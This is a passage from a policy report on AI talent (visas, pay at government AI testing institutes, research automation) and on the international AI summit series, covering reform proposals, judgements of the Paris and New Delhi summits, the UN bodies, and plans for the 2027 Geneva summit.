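The other event was the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, in which companies won about half of the visas they applied for. A computer chose the winners at random, so unlucky companies were otherwise much like lucky ones. Glennon found that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa it was refused, and the most international companies hired 0.9. The jobs went especially to China, India and Canada, and the effect was largest for research jobs.

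So if the government refused 1,000 visas, companies would add about 400 jobs abroad on average. Glennon didn't show what happened to the other 600. Some companies may have hired Americans, and others may have left the work undone. Kirk Doran, an economist at Notre Dame, told CBS News that the new fee could greatly increase demand for available American workers. In a study of earlier lotteries, Doran and two colleagues found that companies that won extra visas employed fewer other workers than they otherwise would have. Some of their results conflict with those of later lottery studies, so it is still uncertain how many refused visas lead to jobs for Americans.

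Glennon's data end in 2014 and cover all kinds of skilled work, not AI in particular. They also leave out purely domestic companies, which have no foreign office to expand. In written testimony to the Senate's budget committee, Glennon argued that start-ups are more likely to fail when they can't hire immigrants. If the same pattern holds in AI, a large company that is refused a visa for a researcher can employ that person in Toronto or Beijing, while a start-up loses the researcher. Neither result would do much to help the United States stay ahead of China.

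### Governments as employers

Governments also compete with companies for the people who test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute adds a special allowance to ordinary civil service pay, which has let it advertise salaries of up to £145,000 (about $190,000) for its most senior technical staff. Most American federal specialists can't earn more than about $200,000. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in the United States at $315,000 to $560,000, not including shares. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive accused him of exaggerating.

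Even allowing for San Francisco's high cost of living and London's lower technology salaries, a senior tester could probably double their pay by leaving. If the British institute raised 100 people from $190,000 to $400,000, it would cost an extra $21 million a year, about a quarter of its annual budget. The American centre's entire $10 million would pay for 25 people at that salary, with nothing left for computers.

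Public institutes can also offer staff access to several companies' unreleased models and to classified information about weapons, and some people would rather check the companies than work for them. The British institute's early senior hires included Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who had both worked at OpenAI. Short secondments can bring in people who wouldn't take a permanent pay cut, but a tester who expects to return to the company whose model they are testing has a conflict of interest.

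Looser visa rules would help the institutes less than they would help companies, because most American federal jobs are open only to citizens, and work on biological or nuclear weapons requires a security clearance. Institutes therefore depend heavily on people their own country has trained, and training people is the slowest way for a country to gain talent.

### Whether AI reduces the need for researchers

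All of these policies are based on the assumption that people will keep doing the research. But Anthropic estimates that AI already leads about 26% of its research and development, and the share has risen quickly. If the trend continues, a government might get more research from an extra data centre than from a thousand more doctoral students, most of whom would graduate after AI had transformed the job.

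Partial automation, however, can make the remaining people more valuable. As a rough illustration, if AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI did 90%, it would finish ten times as fast. In both cases, the pace depends on the people doing the rest. A country with more of them could run more projects at once, provided it had the compute. This argument fails only when AI can do nearly everything, including choosing the questions and checking the answers.

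The British institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that checking is still a weakness. A company that relied on such a model without skilled staff would progress faster but miss more of its mistakes.

Governments don't know how soon AI will be able to do researchers' work, so it makes sense to favour policies that produce results quickly. Letting a foreign doctoral student stay after graduation adds a researcher next year, while a new undergraduate programme trains people for work that AI may be able to do by the 2030s. The case for recruitment seems strongest at the institutes that test AI models, because if they left the checking to AI, they would be relying on the companies' own models to judge whether those models are safe.

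## How participants and researchers judge the summits

Several of the people who have judged the AI summits in print helped to organise them, advised the hosts or ran official side events. They know things about the negotiations that outsiders can't learn from a declaration or a budget, but many also have a stake in the series. They mostly agree that the summits lack a way to track promises, but disagree about whether the series should go back to a small group or give more people a say.

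### The Oxford group's proposals

The most detailed plan for reform is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a 2025 memo published shortly before the Paris summit by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group. Some of its 30 authors were closely involved in the summits. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up its AI Safety Institute, and was one of Britain's two chief negotiators for Seoul. Yoshua Bengio chairs the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Two others worked for Google DeepMind. According to the memo, individual authors do not necessarily support every recommendation.

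The Oxford group wanted the summits to keep the most capable AI as their main subject, because no other forum concentrates on it. It proposed splitting each summit into two tracks to make room for other subjects. Countries that build or regulate advanced AI would form a core track, with the leading companies as members or observers. In an open track, a much larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public, and the host would choose the topics.

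The Seoul plan for severe-risk thresholds shows how this might have worked. Officials from the core countries would have met between summits, without an exhibition or a crowd of leaders, to review the draft proposals. If no government had written any, the officials would have found out while there was still time to act. A small permanent staff would have kept the record and passed it to the French hosts. In Paris, ministers in the core track would have had the proposals on their agenda, while a hundred governments discussed cheaper computing in a separate session.

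The table compares the memo's six recommendations with what had happened by late 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two tracks of participation | Not adopted |
| A small secretariat that lasts from one summit to the next | Not adopted |
| Three consecutive hosts plan the agenda together | Hosts still set their own agendas |
| Countries bid to host, regions take turns, and the choice is made two years ahead | Hosts known up to 2028, but without a bidding system |
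| Annual summits with technical meetings in between | Summits roughly annual; no regular technical meetings |
| Regular contact with the UN and the institute network | Some contact, but no mention of the new UN bodies in the New Delhi Declaration |

In July 2026, an update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* welcomed the growth in participation and the naming of future hosts. It again called for two tracks, a secretariat, joint agendas and technical meetings, so most of the original plan had still not been carried out after 18 months.

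The lack of technical meetings matters more as the summits get further apart. About six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and 12 between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva is 16 months. A UN scientific panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Brookings. At that rate, task length would grow five- to 16-fold between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

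Better organisation would solve only part of the problem. A secretariat could have reminded the Seoul ministers of their deadline, but it couldn't have made them willing to set a threshold that might hold back a company at home. The memo concedes that keeping governments committed matters more than any particular design. Choosing where to house the secretariat is also political. The OECD already does this kind of work for other groups, but its members are mostly rich countries and don't include China.

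### Judgements of the Paris summit

Three weeks before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, proposed three tests for it: the organisers should secure the future of the series, attract senior people from the United States and China, and show progress on earlier promises. GovAI published the article on its website. Two months earlier, it had run an official preparatory conference with the British institute, where companies gave updates on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

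Paris did only moderately well on these tests. The series continued, but Knott, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the joint statement didn't really guarantee another summit. Knott also noticed that it didn't mention Bengio's scientific report. The American vice president attended, but his government refused to sign the statement, which China signed.

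The third test is the most interesting. The scientific report and several companies' frameworks came out in time, but the French organisers left out any session for companies to report on those frameworks, according to the RUSI commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet. The deadline influenced the companies that cared about it, and nobody at the summit publicly questioned the ones that had missed it.

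Campos and Touzet called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management". Campos founded SaferAI, so he was likely to judge a summit mainly by what it did for risk management. He and Touzet were more hopeful about Britain's refusal to sign, which they thought might lead to a British and European group committed to safe AI. That looks optimistic now that Britain has endorsed a New Delhi text that does not contain the word "safety".

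They supported the Oxford group's two tracks and suggested a new forum if that idea failed. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology, where experts from rival governments discussed civilian uses during the Cold War. Talking about benefits helped the two sides build a lasting forum that also dealt with dangers. This precedent is useful, but it partly undermines the complaint about Paris. If rivals find it easier to start with benefits, a summit about opportunities could lead to talks about dangers, provided someone eventually raises them.

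### Judgements of the New Delhi summit

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by people who attended the New Delhi summit, described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India had opened it to 300,000 people. The article still reported some serious discussion of safety, mostly about how to test models that have become too capable for existing tests. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government then endorsed a declaration full of voluntary measures. The article took this as a hopeful sign that Washington may accept international cooperation as long as it stays non-binding.

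The article is less convincing when it reports that many panellists agreed with Brookings' own recommendations on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. Brookings had released those recommendations to coincide with the summit, and panellists have little reason to contradict a report that has just come out.

Konstantinos Komaitis's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (DFRLab, 2026) gave India more credit. He thought African, Asian and Latin American countries had shaped the tone of the discussion for the first time, though not yet its substance. He regretted that the declaration contained no way to enforce or measure anything, but added that the earlier summits weren't designed to produce binding standards either. He was particularly struck that the declaration ignored the UN's new AI bodies, which were due to meet in less than five months.

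The sharpest criticism came partly from India, in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Hickok and colleagues agreed that the summit had let in far more civil society groups and academics, especially from poorer countries. But these people spoke on panels while governments and companies made the decisions elsewhere. Hickok and colleagues wrote that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". On the day of the prime minister's speech, civil society representatives weren't allowed in.

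RUSI's Campos and Touzet thought the summits had lost their focus by expanding. Hickok and colleagues welcomed the new topics and guests but objected that most of the guests had no influence over the outcome. They also feared that countries without their own technology would end up renting models from large American companies, despite the declaration's promises about sovereignty.

### How much the authors' roles matter

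The judgements overlap partly because some of the same people made them, so counting each publication as independent support for reform would count some people twice. Four of the five people who wrote the GovAI article also signed the Oxford memo, and RUSI's commentators cite the memo when they recommend two tracks. Another of the memo's authors works for the Future of Life Institute. Bello (2026), in *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, credits the institute with a "significant role" at the British, Korean and French summits.

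The Oxford group also took part in the summit process it was assessing. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held an official preparatory event for the New Delhi summit with two Indian think tanks. Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* lists "helping set the agenda" for the summit among the group's work. An organisation that sees this as an achievement is unlikely to conclude that the summits are not worth holding. AI companies have interests too. The memo proposes giving leading AI developers a place in the core track, and two of its authors worked for one of those developers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, which states that donations don't influence its findings.

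Participants may still be right about the summits, and some of their statements are more credible because they go against their own interests. The Oxford group admitted that the series' weak organisation was limiting its long-term effect on policy, and Hickok and colleagues criticised the New Delhi summit after running a side event there for more than 400 people. But even an honest participant can't observe what would have happened without a summit. De Zoete knows better than almost anyone how the British institute began, but he can't know whether ministers would have funded it without the Bletchley summit.

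The published judgements probably also make the summits look more important than a survey of all 193 UN members would. Officials who thought a summit was pointless mostly don't publish articles about it, and governments that stayed away have nothing to report.

### A small meeting or a large one

The main argument for a small meeting is that only a few governments have the companies, chips or testers to do much about frontier AI directly. Every additional government has to accept the text, so a technical agreement gets vaguer as the group grows. A small meeting could also suit China. Dennis and colleagues noted that Beijing regards itself as a founding member of the AI summits, but not of Western-led groups such as the G7. They considered the UN good at bringing countries together but poorly suited to working out technical details between major powers.

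The objection concerns the countries left out of the memo's proposed 16-member core track, which would consist of the EU, five of its member states, Australia, Britain, Canada, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The list includes no African or Latin American countries, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part at Bletchley and an AI-assisted pandemic would reach them too. Under the memo's rules, only core members could host summits or vote on future hosts. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so it could not have hosted the 2027 summit under these rules.

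Supporters of a small meeting can reply that the list is only a suggestion, that its members could change, and that countries outside the core would still benefit if the core agreed on proper safety limits. That is true, but small meetings have a weaker record than these supporters suggest. The Seoul summit was small and focused clearly on safety, but its ministers never published the proposals on thresholds that they had planned, so a small group may be necessary for that kind of agreement but isn't enough to secure it.

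The argument for a large meeting is based on what most governments want. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its own AI meeting in July 2026, and Brookings reports that governments ranked help with building their AI capacity first. A summit that offers them only a discussion of dangerous models may lose their interest, and they would have little reason to adopt rules they had no part in writing.

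Governments were the only group to put capacity first, and most of the others ranked safety first. Organisations that write to the UN aren't typical of the public, so these rankings don't establish what people want. The rankings do suggest that concern about safety extends beyond a few rich governments, and that a large meeting could spend more time on safety without losing participants' interest.

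The two tracks are meant to give each side what it wants, and they might well produce better work on frontier AI. The open track is the weak point, because the memo recommends concentrating political declarations on the core track. That would leave most countries with discussions and perhaps some projects, but fewer promises to hold anyone to. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to meet together at future summits. Separating the decision-makers from other participants even more formally would worsen the problem they describe, unless the open track could put items on the core track's agenda.

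### The UN Dialogue and the scientific panel

The UN General Assembly has set up two AI bodies with one resolution. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all member states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes reports to inform it.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports several thousand participants from more than 170 countries. They discussed the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, a much lower-level representative than it had sent to Paris.

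Six months before the Dialogue, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". At a private discussion that Brookings helped run two weeks after the Dialogue, several people thought it had gone fairly well, and some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance. Others found the Dialogue's discussion abstract. Brookings kept the speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell which of them had worked on the Dialogue.

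The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The membership list published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) includes researchers from Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and Iran. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are the co-chairs. In their first report, the members estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. They warned that methods of controlling AI agents are falling behind the agents' abilities. They made no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

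The UN panel's report partly duplicates the International AI Safety Report. Bengio has a leading role in both, and both discuss the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is clear. The UN panel also covers child safety, human rights and the environment. A government that distrusts a report commissioned at a British summit may find the UN's version easier to accept, which is a reasonable argument for having both, but small ministries will still have to read two long, overlapping reports.

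The Dialogue could take over the subjects that every country wants to discuss, such as access and skills, leaving summit hosts more time for frontier AI, much as the Oxford group hoped. So far this hasn't happened. The New Delhi summit concentrated on access just before the UN took up the same subject, and neither meeting gave governments a place to work out limits for dangerous models. Any relief may also be brief. Although the panel has a three-year mandate, the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless the General Assembly extends it.

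### What Switzerland has decided

The next summit will take place at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the New York meeting. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making sure that people can use it safely and responsibly. The announcement doesn't mention frontier models or a review of earlier promises, but either could still be added, because the Swiss want to keep the programme open enough to respond to new developments.

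The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations. She was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She could be a good choice for a summit that needs technical work, since CERN depends on many governments paying for the same machines over decades. A series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva will be open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

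The organisers of the 2027 Geneva summit expect to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The money comes from the existing federal budget and outside contributors, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Sponsors may not influence the official agenda or the political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) described the budget as rather small, although Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, was confident of success.

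Swiss officials seem to have listened to some of the criticism. At an online workshop in May, they told the Global Network Initiative and other participants that they wanted more continuity between summits and didn't want to duplicate the UN Dialogue. But when Rösti announced the dates at the Dialogue, he emphasised developing countries' participation in AI, which was already one of the UN's main subjects. Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, argued in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the summit had to do more than end with a nice group photo. He will be able to ask ministers about the results in parliament.

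The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced this in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo (2026). Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) adds that the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit. In April, Hickok and colleagues still considered the Emirati plans unconfirmed, and a month later Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan were interested in hosting. It's hard to say when the decision became final because there is no formal procedure for choosing a host.

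The co-chairing arrangement gives the next host a year of practice and resembles part of the Oxford group's plan for joint agendas, but it doesn't guarantee that promises carry over from one summit to the next. India co-chaired the Paris summit, whose statement backed the UN's new AI bodies, and then left those bodies out of its own summit's declaration.

### Who will keep track of the promises

After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society, promised in *Building Momentum* to track past and future summit commitments and to establish "exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular calls to prepare advice for the Swiss hosts. It gave no publication date, list of commitments to be covered or grading method. The offer is about as vague as the commitments it is meant to track, and it will count as follow-through only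 when Partnership on AI publishes results that others can check.

Government promises need a tracker more than company promises, which already get some outside attention through METR's list of safety policies and the Future of Life Institute's grades. Partnership on AI may also find governments easier to criticise than companies, since people from Microsoft and Google DeepMind spoke at its event in New Delhi.

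Participants in the May workshop suggested marking each promise with a traffic light, as some groups do when they track how countries follow up on UN human rights reviews. The scientific report that the Seoul ministers wanted before Paris would get a green light, and anyone with questions could ask its chair. The ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds would get a red light. No single person or body was responsible for that plan, so the tracker would have to list all 27 countries and the EU.
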